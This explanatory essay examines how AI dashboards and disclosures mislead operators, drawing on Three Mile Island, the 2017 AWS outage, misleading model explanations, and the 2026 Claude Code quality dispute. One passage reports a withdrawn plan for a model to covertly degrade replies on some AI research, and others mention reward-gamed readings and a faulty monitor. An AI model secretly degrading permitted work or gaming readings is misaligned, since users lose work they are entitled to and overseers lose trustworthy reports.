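The two groups of studies seem to differ in whether the display contains something that varies with the quality of the answer and that the reader can use. Two explanations are more likely to be inconsistent when one of them is wrong. The alternative analyses in the path maps showed people how much a result depended on the agent's choices. By contrast, a model can write a one-sided argument for any answer, and a list of completed steps may look the same whether the work is good or bad.

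Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If every answer comes with a fluent explanation, reading the explanation leaves the chance that the answer is right at 80%. If the display instead flags conflicting sources for 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it flags 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A flagged answer then has a 40% chance of being right, and an unflagged answer has a 90% chance (72 of 80). A reader who adjusts their trust to match will make better decisions, but their average trust over all 100 answers will still be 80%, so a survey of average trust would show no effect.

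The persona chart could belong to either group. Its readings change with the chatbot's instructions, but nobody has shown that they help people predict what the chatbot will do. Researchers could test this by asking participants to predict specific replies from unfamiliar chatbots, with only half the participants seeing the chart.

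## How can a display mislead when its numbers are correct?

A dashboard can show correct numbers and still mislead the reader about the system, often because the reader mistakes the quantity shown for a different one. The best-documented case involves a light in the control room of a nuclear power plant.

### The wrong quantity

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the staff believed the valve had closed, did not heed other indications, and let the leak continue for over two hours.

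Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the staff worried about overfilling the system and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if they had not cut the flow, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

The plant added the light as an improvement after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the commission. Operators could have caught the error from other evidence, such as the temperature of the pipe behind the valve. But a hot pipe probably no longer stood out, because that pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The plant's procedures required staff to close a backup valve at 130°F, and nobody had done so.

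An AI agent's dashboard can easily present a command as if it were the result. If the log records that the agent called its email tool, and the dashboard shows "email sent" without waiting for the mail server's reply, the operator knows only that the agent issued the command. Timing can reveal this fault. If a valve's indicator light changes the moment a command goes out, before the valve has had time to move, the light can't be showing the valve's position.

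### Names that claim too much

Some dashboards use labels that no measurement supports, unlike "Email sent", which describes something the software could have checked. AgentFace, for example, gives each AI agent a pixel-art face to show its "mood", such as focused, frustrated or calm. Its slogan is "Trust your agents because you can read them", but the mood is whatever the developer's code sends. In the product's own example, a message containing the emotion "happy" and the intensity 1.0 produces a happy face, and neither value has to come from the agent.

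One sample agent is labeled "Retrying build (2/5)" and "Stressed". The retry count is useful, and a developer could write a rule that makes the face look stressed after a second attempt. An operator who knew the rule could use the face as a warning. Without the rule, "Stressed" suggests that the agent may start to work badly under pressure, which a retry count doesn't show.

Alive Intelligence's *Self-State System* describes an AI character called Wybe whose inner state consists of six numbers, including energy, confidence and curiosity. Energy runs from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.0001 every millisecond regardless of what the character is doing, so a full bar would empty in ten seconds if nothing refilled it. A "consciousness stream" shows prewritten sentences when a number crosses a threshold. The sentence "There's a warmth I want to hold onto..." appears when valence, the character's positive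 or negative tone, is above 0.5. Valence starts at 0.6, so this sentence can appear before anything has happened to the character. A comment in the code describes slower changes as "more believable".

The energy number does affect the character's behavior, though. It sets the maximum length of a reply at 150 tokens plus 250 times the energy, or 325 tokens at the starting value of 0.7. Below 0.1, the software delays replies that aren't urgent. Energy is therefore a real part of the internal state. "Reply length limit" would be a fairly accurate label for it, whereas "energy" can make people think that the character is tired.

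A dashboard's name can also make useful information sound like more than it is. Joey's *Building a Consciousness Monitor for AI Agents* describes a dashboard for an agent called Hermes, with 13 tabs showing information including stored memories, past sessions, scheduled jobs, estimated costs and the health of connected services. An engineer would want most of this, and few engineers will take "consciousness" literally on a screen with a Blade Runner theme, but someone who sees only a screenshot in a sales presentation might.

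A reader can spot an inflated name by covering it up and describing how the software gets the value. The label "Energy" would surprise anyone who looked at the code and found a timer. "Number of attempts so far" is a dull label, but it matches what the code counts.

### Equal drawing of unequal evidence

A cautious label doesn't help much if the design makes every reading look equally reliable. *Neural Transparency* shows its persona scores as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits. The researchers chose a circle partly because a list draws attention to whatever is at the top. They also wanted people to be able to see the chatbot's personality from the jagged outline without reading individual values.

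These are sensible reasons, but the hallucination score did much worse in validation than the empathy score. Both appear on the chart as the same kind of wedge, so a reader who looks only at the outline can't tell which parts are unreliable.

The percentages can also mislead because they look like probabilities. Someone who sees 40% for hallucination might conclude that the chatbot will make things up in four answers out of ten, but the figure is only a rescaled score. The true rate could be 2% or 60%, since nobody measured it.

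Alarms caused similar trouble at Three Mile Island. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the staff could not suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. One shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A dashboard would repeat this mistake if it showed the same red icon for a failed spelling check and a deleted database.

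A display can mislead by presenting all its readings in the same way, because instruments for different traits are rarely equally accurate. If the readings all have the same style and number of digits, the operator should ask how well each instrument did in testing. A designer could draw the chart wedges for less accurate readings in grey or as outlines. The operator should also ask what any percentage is a percentage of.

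### Averages and selection

A single figure can hide even more than a uniform chart. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles simple questions and disputed payments, and the dashboard shows the overall share it gets right. These figures are invented:

| Month | Simple questions | Disputed payments | Overall (shown on the dashboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 475 of 500 right (95%) | 325 of 500 right (65%) | 800 of 1,000 right (80%) |
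| June | 744 of 800 right (93%) | 120 of 200 right (60%) | 864 of 1,000 right (86.4%) |

The dashboard shows a clear improvement, although the chatbot has become worse at both tasks and now gets two in five disputed payments wrong. The average rose because a larger share of the questions were simple. The chatbot's failures may have contributed to this rise by leading customers with disputed payments to give up and phone the bank.

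A single accuracy figure for TalkTuner would have hidden the gap in accuracy between men and women. Google DeepMind's simplest probe failed on long inputs because it averaged over them.

Smoothing a reading over time delays bad news. At each update, Alive Intelligence adds 65% of the old value to 35% of the new one. Suppose a dashboard applied this formula to an agent's success rate, and the rate suddenly fell from 90% to 10%. Over the next three updates, the gauge would show 62%, about 44% and 32%. An alarm set to go off below 50% would sound one update late.

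The choice of which cases to count affects a figure even before any averaging. If an agent starts 100 runs, finishes 60 and succeeds in 54, its vendor can truthfully report a success rate of 90% among finished runs or 54% among all runs. Leaving cases out isn't dishonest if the publisher says so next to the figure, as Amplifying does with its count of Devin's pull requests.

A reader should be suspicious of an average that comes without the number of cases, a breakdown by type and a list of exclusions. A large change in the number or mix of cases is also a warning sign, especially when the average improves at the same time.

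### Explanations that leave out the objectionable part

A vendor can also disclose only some of the factors that a system's decisions depend on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how much this could change people's trust in a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. All the students said it should not use race or gender, and their top choices for what it should use were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. It was still 83% accurate on records of real defendants.

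Next, they wrote an algorithm to produce simple if-then rules that would explain the model. Researchers often judge such explanations by their fidelity, which is how often the explanation gives the same output as the model:

fidelity = 1 − (cases where they disagree / all cases)

If an explanation's rules and the model disagree on 2 defendants out of 100, the explanation's fidelity is 98%. Lakkaraju and Bastani made three explanations, each with fidelity above 97%. They showed 41 students either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

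| What the students saw | Race and gender mentioned? | Jail terms and missed court dates mentioned? | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be chance. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so leaving out race and gender probably accounts for most of the larger gap. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but were evidently still misled.

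An explanation can match a model's decisions and still mislead because facts about people are correlated. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses the prohibited one, and the explanation refers only to the acceptable one. The explanation matches the model's output in every case, so its fidelity is 100%, but it is wrong about which feature the model uses. Real data rarely contains such a perfect substitute, but a postcode can carry much of the same information as race.

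A display can mislead by omission, and a sign of this is that it leaves out something a critic would ask about first. If an explanation of a bail model never mentions race, the reader can't conclude that the model ignores race. When six students could explore the model through several explanations, using a tool that can show how it treats defendants of different races, only one of them trusted the model.

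The participants were students answering a hypothetical question about a small set of rules, so the exact percentages won't apply to operators of AI agents. But an agent's summary of its reasoning could mislead people in the same way. It might correctly list the documents that supported an answer but leave out the user's remark that prompted the answer.

### When the display fails with the system

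A display may also work well until something goes wrong. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many other services rely on. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a public status page for reporting outages. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that staff couldn't update the page's entries for individual services because the editing tool also depended on S3.

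The faulty command was entered at 9:37 a.m., and AWS staff regained the ability to edit the status page's entries at 11:37. In the meantime, they posted news on Twitter and in a banner on the page. The entries may well have been correct when last changed, but a customer who looked only at them would have found no news of the outage. AWS has since spread the editing tool across several regions. In its account of a later disruption, AWS (2021) describes an internal network that hosts monitoring alongside other basic services, such as authorization. A fault in such a network can affect the monitoring as well as the services.

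Three Mile Island's instruments also worked worst during the accident, when the staff most needed them. Several went off the scale because nobody had designed them to follow an accident. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed, permanently losing some of the information.

An AI agent's dashboard is most at risk of showing stale data when the same program runs the agent and reports on it. If the program crashes halfway through a task, the dashboard might go on showing "running tests" beside a green icon. Operators can notice this if the display gives the time of its last update. AgentFace does this well by printing the time since the last update next to each face and including a "heartbeat" that stops when the signals stop. A number that never changes, or that stays at the very end of its scale, is as suspect as an old timestamp.

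### Optimising the reading

A gauge can also stop tracking what it once did because somebody has a reason to change the reading. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were giving the company's internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard that ranked staff by token use. Amazon had told them that the ranking would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway.

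At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard for the company's roughly 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, calculated that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's standard prices, though Meta was probably paying much less. Both companies have since taken their leaderboards down. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, Amazon's AI costs had risen without a matching rise in business value.

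The token counts were presumably accurate throughout, and they may have been a fair sign of productivity before anyone competed over them. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Once a high count brought status, it could come from either a productive engineer or an agent doing pointless work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company's real goal was to get people to use more AI, in which case the leaderboard worked as intended.

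Training can also make a reading taken from a model misleading. If a vendor rewards a model for a high confidence rating or a low toxicity score, training will favour whatever improves the number, which may be easier to change than the model's behaviour. Anthropic's early autoencoder runs had a problem of this kind, with scores rising as the descriptions turned to gibberish.

Operators can look for a gauge that keeps improving while results that nobody is rewarded for stay the same or get worse. For a coding agent, those results might be the number of customer complaints or the cost per finished task. Operators can also ask the vendor whether it used the gauge's readings in training. A vendor that keeps at least one gauge out of training can check the others against it.

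### Carelessness and intent

A display can mislead in any of these ways without anyone intending it. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) distinguish "dark patterns", which are designed to trick people, from "explainability pitfalls", which mislead people unintentionally. They had encountered such a pitfall in one of their earlier experiments.

People with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically, but two described their actions in words and the third displayed only numbers. Each number was an estimate of how useful one of the available actions would be. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

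Participants with and without a background in AI both put too much faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those who knew about AI associated mathematics with logical thinking and judged the robot with the numbers more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. Many also expected to be able to use the numbers later to predict or correct its behaviour, but the numbers would have been little help because they don't show why one action is better than another. Participants without a background in AI thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

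Ehsan and Riedl showed the numbers in good faith, but they point out that someone with worse motives could use the same effect on purpose. They don't think good intentions excuse a designer from looking for pitfalls. They also suggest letting users explore what-if questions, which would make users think about an explanation before accepting it.

In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) use "dark pattern" for systems that gain people's trust without being trustworthy, though they hope most designers mean well. They trace the problem partly to research that tries to make people trust a system rather than make the system trustworthy. I think this broader use of the term, which doesn't depend on the designer's intent, is more practical for an operator deciding whether to rely on a display, because the operator can't see the designer's motives on the screen.

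Motives are easier to judge after someone has pointed out the problem. AWS changed its editing tool after the 2017 outage and published the reason. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about problems with the room, but the utility took no corrective action.

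## What do vendors choose to show, and why?

Operators see only the readings a vendor puts on the screen, and the vendor can remove them. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic removed two kinds of information from the default display of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the same months, the agent's work got worse for many users, and some suspected the company of hiding the decline. The dispute is unusually well documented because users kept logs and Anthropic later published what had gone wrong.

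### What disappeared from the screen

In February, Claude Code stopped naming the files it read and the text it searched for. Users saw "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern" instead. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that early versions could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but that the agent now often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and its output could overwhelm a terminal window. Staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

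Some users had relied on the file names to catch mistakes early. One chief technology officer explained that files containing the word "payment" might belong to unrelated parts of a business, so the first few names showed whether the agent was looking in the right place. Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files. The most serious objection came from a user who relies on a screen reader, which speaks every line aloud. Sighted people can skim past extra output, but this user now had to choose between too little information and far too much.

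Cherny conceded that the team had "missed the mark" for some users. He changed the existing "verbose" setting to bring back the file names without the agent's reasoning. The setting kept its old name, though, so anyone who had already tried it and found it too wordy had little reason to try it again.

Then, in March, Claude Code stopped showing by default its summaries of the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. In one user's logs, the text was missing from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. Three other changes affected the agent's work in the same period.

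| Start (2026) | Change | What users could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | File names collapse to counts | The counts | Names available through a setting |
| 4 March | Default effort drops from high to medium | A dialog and startup notices | Reversed 7 April |
| Early March | Reasoning summaries disappear by default | An empty space | Summaries available through a setting |
| 26 March | A bug discards earlier reasoning | A forgetful agent | Fixed 10 April |
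| 16 April | A hidden instruction limits the agent's text | Shorter messages | Removed 20 April |

### What users inferred

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* noted the irony that Claude had written the attached analysis. The version of the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) draws on 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls.

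The logs no longer held the reasoning, so the analysis estimated its length from the length of each block's "signature", an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the software sends back to Anthropic with the next request. Longer reasoning produces a longer signature, and the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 blocks that still had their text. On this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

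The agent's behavior had changed too. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

So something had probably changed, but the analysis was wrong about the cause. It said the decline "correlates precisely" with the disappearance of the reasoning text, but by its own figures most of the decline happened before the text disappeared. The user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects, and new kinds of work may need a different amount of reading. The length of a typical block also doesn't measure the total amount of reasoning, since a model can write more, shorter blocks.

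One of the most striking figures is also one of the weakest. A script that looked for phrases the agent used when giving up early or dodging responsibility went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* repeated the contrast. But the user wrote the script in response to those incidents, adding each phrase after the agent had used it, so it would almost inevitably show nothing for the earlier period.

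Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied on Hacker News that hiding the text was a "UI-only change" that affected neither the reasoning nor how much of it the model could do. He said the missing text had probably distorted the analysis. He pointed instead to two other changes. The newest model, Opus 4.6, had set its own reasoning length since 9 February, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

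On the available evidence, his explanation of the display was right, but missing text can't explain the drop in late February because the logs were still complete then. The February change to the model's reasoning might explain it. Neither side could settle this in public. Users could observe the agent's behavior and had some encrypted text, while Anthropic could look up the settings and the reasoning but had not yet reproduced the problems users described.

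The analysis ends with a note in Claude's own voice, which admits that it can't tell "from the inside" whether it is thinking deeply.

### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to the lower effort setting, the bug and the hidden instruction, all of which were in the software around the model.

Anthropic had lowered the effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company announced the change in a dialog and later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. The effort label was accurate throughout, but it was little help to people who didn't look at it. One Hacker News user noticed the change only after the quality of the output had fallen, and lost perhaps a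 day of work.

The bug was harder to see. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. An agent that had decided to leave a file alone because another program depended on it would still have a record of what it had done, but not of why, and might later edit the file. The repeated clearing also made requests cost more to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

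This bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's daily use of the product, partly because a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic calls the display change unrelated to the bug and doesn't explain how it had this effect. Still, a display change that doesn't alter the model's reasoning can evidently make a fault in that reasoning harder to find.

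The hidden instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Telling a model to write less, as opposed to hiding text it has already written, can damage its work.

None of the three causes began before 4 March, so the post-mortem doesn't explain the February decline in Laurenzo's logs. Some users took a later comment by Cherny to mean that the model sometimes gave itself too little time to reason, but the post-mortem doesn't mention that possibility.

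Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported for Fortune that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The programmer Willison (2026), however, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Many customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. It also says that it never degrades its models on purpose. Lower effort saves computing power as well as time, and an outsider cannot establish which mattered more.

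Two readings could have shortened the argument without revealing any of the reasoning. One, asked for in the analysis, is a count of the reasoning tokens used in each request, which would have confirmed or ruled out the February drop. The other is the share of earlier reasoning still available to the model, which would have exposed the bug the first time someone resumed an old session.

### What the product shows now

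Anthropic has shown less of its models' reasoning with successive generations. According to its 2025 guide *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. Newer models omit even the summaries by default. Claude Code's interactive sessions show reasoning as a collapsed stub by default, according to *UI & Display* in the settings guide copied by brewpirate.

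The logs on a user's own computer have the same gap. In *The text in Claude Code’s extended thinking*, McCanna found that these logs held encrypted signatures that only Anthropic can read, and advised people to know this before promising anyone an audit trail.

While the agent works, the screen shows a verb such as "Architecting" or "Baking". Anthropic's *Settings reference* explains that these verbs rotate and that users can replace them. Afterwards the screen shows a line such as "Cooked for 1m 6s", in which only the time is a measurement. Some other readings depend on the company using the agent. It can cap the effort its programmers use, and any higher setting then runs at the cap. It can also set the cost display to use its negotiated prices, or to mark up every figure by as much as ten times.

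Changes to the agent's memory still happen where few people will look. On 4 November, one line among dozens in Anthropic's list of changes (2026) disclosed that the company had removed an earlier fix that preserved the model's reasoning in some older conversations. When a user resumes one of these conversations, "that thinking can now be dropped".

OpenAI also withholds its models' full reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 post on a cryptography blog, says that ChatGPT displays summaries, while developers' applications receive an encrypted copy that they can only send back. But OpenAI gives developers a count of reasoning tokens, and SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, finds the same count in the records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Google let developers read the raw reasoning of its Gemini models in AI Studio, its testing tool, until May 2025, when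 it switched to summaries over objections from developers who had used the full text to find faults. Its programming interface, like OpenAI's, has reported the number of reasoning tokens.

### Reasons for showing less

Vendors give several reasons for withholding parts of the internal state, and most are sensible. But a good reason for hiding one thing often doesn't justify everything the vendor has hidden, so each reason is worth comparing with what the vendor left out.

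People who watch agents for a living told Pu and colleagues that clutter is a real problem. The problem has grown as agents have improved. In an interview with Willison, Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, recalled having to monitor "every single little thing" the first version did. This supports a short default display with the details one keystroke away. It doesn't explain why the short version should give the number of files, which nobody in the February thread could find a use for, when three file names would take up little more room. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* explains why Qwen Code, a rival terminal agent, instead shows all tool output and reasoning by default. Its optional compact mode hides most of this but still shows errors and approval requests in full, since users most need to see these.

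Speed is a weaker reason to leave out the reasoning text. Anthropic says that doing so lets the answer start appearing sooner, which matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's reply. But it also says in the same guide that summaries add "minimal" delay, which matters little when an agent works for an hour. Leaving out the text doesn't save customers money either, because they pay for all the reasoning tokens either way.

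Vendors also worry that competitors will train their own models on the reasoning, a practice called distillation. One Hacker News user asked why Anthropic would worry about this if its own research suggests that displayed reasoning is often an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer. Another replied that writing the text still improves a model's performance, and text that helps one model solve problems may help train another. This is a good argument for withholding the full text, but a weaker one for withholding a token count, from which a competitor could learn very little.

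OpenAI gave another reason for hiding raw reasoning when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. It wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it didn't want to train the model to make that text presentable, as it would be under pressure to do if customers could read it all. This may be the best reason for hiding raw reasoning, but it benefits the public only if the vendor does the monitoring and tells people what it finds.

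Whether privacy justifies hiding a model's reasoning depends on who would see it. Reasoning can repeat whatever the model has read. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes an experiment in which a social security number from one session appeared in another account after the author transferred the encrypted block. A bank should therefore not show its chatbot's reasoning to every customer. But the bank already holds the records the chatbot was reading, so privacy is no reason for a vendor to hide the reasoning from the bank.

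Security can justify withholding even a number, such as the length of a model's hidden reasoning. The same author showed that this length can reveal a secret in an application's instructions if an attacker gets the model to reason longer for one value of the secret than for another. The risk comes from strangers who can question the system, so here too an operator could see the number without the public seeing it.

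Anthropic went much further in June 2026, when it planned to limit what its new model, Claude Fable 5, would do for some AI research without telling the people affected. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" on topics such as the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits would affect around 30% of their requests. They would have had no way to tell a deliberate limit from a model that was bad at the task. The company withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A vendor can restrict dangerous help and keep the details of its filter secret while still telling users when the filter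 has been applied.

A vendor may also hide a reading because it looks bad, though it is unlikely to admit this. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reports that developers at workshops in London worried about how much agents now do unsupervised, and some complained that the reasoning had vanished. Wu told a journalist that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the company had communicated too little. The developers had only Wu's word for this, though it may be true.

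### Should silence count as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that vendors should end up disclosing nearly everything without being forced to. If readers treat silence as bad news, every vendor except the worst has something to gain by disclosing.

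Suppose many vendors have products with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its own quality and can publish it for free, but can't lie about it. If a vendor publishes nothing, readers start by guessing that its quality is the average, 50. Every vendor above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they do, the silent vendors average 25, so sensible readers lower their guess and more vendors gain by publishing.

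| Readers' guess about a silent vendor | Vendors that gain by publishing | Average quality of those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | Above 25 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 6.25 |

The process continues until only a vendor with a quality of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling.

The process requires readers who are suspicious enough. If half the readers still assume that a silent vendor is average, they guess that its quality is 50, while the rest guess lower. The process then stops at a quality of about 33. Vendors below that stay silent, and their products average about 17. The suspicious readers correctly guess 17, while the others still guess 50.

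Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people are suspicious enough of withheld information in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their lab game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or reported nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning implies that anyone with a number above 1 should report it. Players reported high numbers but often withheld low ones, which earned them more because guessers tended to overestimate the numbers they weren't told. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after each round.

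A company choosing software has more time and money at stake than a player in a laboratory. But the players knew that a number existed and that somebody had decided to withhold it. An operator may not know that the vendor has a reading of discarded reasoning. Operators also rarely find out what a missing reading would have shown, so they don't get the feedback that helped the guessers.

The argument is also weaker when vendors have good reasons for silence. If half of all vendors had to stay silent for security reasons, whatever their quality, a reader's best guess about a silent vendor would be about 41. Any vendor below 41 could then stay silent too, and readers couldn't distinguish it from those with a legitimate excuse. This is one reason to ask whether a vendor's excuse covers the particular thing it withholds. The risk of distillation gives every vendor a reason not to publish raw reasoning,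 so an operator can infer almost nothing about quality from its absence. A vendor that won't give a token count when its competitors do has a much weaker excuse.

The Claude Code users were suspicious and took the missing reasoning as a sign that the model was reasoning less. They were probably right that something had gone wrong but wrong about its connection to the missing text. Suspicion can make readers think less of a product without identifying the fault, and it also reduces their trust in honest vendors.

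### Public results and status pages

AI companies also publish information that anyone can read. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, which listed how its models did on tests of harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI promised to update the page periodically and said it covered only part of the company's testing. Anthropic's Transparency Hub summarizes tests of its main models and gives half-yearly figures on matters such as banned accounts and government requests for data. Google publishes a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and tests, for each major release. The cards can come late. In 2025, the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model became available.

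The vendor chooses the tests on all these pages and can drop one that no longer makes its models look good. To notice a dropped test, a reader has to keep old copies of the pages and compare them.

Even a complete set of results would have been little help to Claude Code's users in March, because the pages describe a model as the company tested it, usually around its release. The faults Anthropic later confirmed were in the product built around the model and did not affect the programming interface other developers use. Every published score could have remained correct while the user's agent forgot what it was doing. Anthropic's original tests also missed the harm from the hidden instruction, which the company found only when it ran a broader set, so publishing the original results would have wrongly reassured people.

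Status pages are much more current, and companies update them within minutes or hours of a fault. They mostly show whether each product is responding and when it has had outages, so an agent that responds promptly but gives bad answers is still listed as available. To cover a case like Claude Code's, a status page would have to include the default effort level, the date the hidden instructions last changed, and the results of a fixed set of tasks that the company runs every day on the public version.

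The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose overall. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. In the December 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average is because the researchers changed some questions, making the test harder, and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The scores don't measure how good a company's models are.

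The largest American developers scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. If people reliably took a company's silence as bad news, a score of 14 would badly hurt a company, and it would hurry to raise it.

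## How can an operator test whether a display is honest?

An operator with an ordinary customer account can test much of a display without the vendor's help, because the operator chooses the system's tasks and can check the results. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, since a display that fails one may not be worth the effort of the harder ones.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to enter suppliers' invoices in its accounts, about 10,000 a month. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, compares the two and records what the wholesaler owes. The vendor's panel shows the current step, the effort setting, the result of a policy check, and a light that turns from green to red when somebody should look at the run. The staff can't reread every invoice, so they want to know whether they can skip checking the ones with a green light.

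### Trace each reading to its source

The wholesaler should first write down where each item on the panel comes from and what the item would show if its measurement stopped. They will find some of this in the vendor's documentation and may learn more from the vendor's support staff.

| Reading | Source | If the measurement stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | Latest tool call in the activity log | The last step, indefinitely |
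| Effort | A setting | The same label, since nothing measures effort |
| Policy check | A rule in the vendor's software | "Passed", if the software treats no result as no problem |
| Light | A score the vendor doesn't explain | Unknown |

A reading fails this test if nobody can name its source, or if it shows a healthy status when no data is arriving. The wholesaler can check some of the answers by cutting a test agent's connection to the accounts system for a few minutes. If the light stays green throughout, it doesn't depend on whether the agent is getting anything done.

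This kind of fault is easy to build by accident. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated checker that reads an agent system's output every day and looks for plausible falsehoods. For five days the checker looked in the wrong place, scanned three disabled jobs and logged a tick each time. Another fault would have recorded "ok" on any day when the checker failed to write its report. Wu found ten silent faults in the checker, mostly through audits and by reading its output sceptically. This is one researcher's experience with one system, but few vendors publish their own monitors' failures.

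### Change the state on purpose

Once the wholesaler knows what a reading is supposed to measure, it can change that and see whether the reading changes too. It needs a test account and some old invoices, and it should run each invoice both unaltered and with a single change.

First, the wholesaler can switch the effort from high to low and watch the agent's work instead of the label. If the agent still takes as long and uses as many tokens over about 20 invoices, the setting may have little effect. Next, the wholesaler can remove a purchase order. The agent then has nothing to compare the invoice with, so the panel fails if it shows a green light. Finally, if company policy requires a manager's approval above $10,000, the wholesaler can submit an unapproved invoice for $12,000. The panel fails if it shows "policy check passed".

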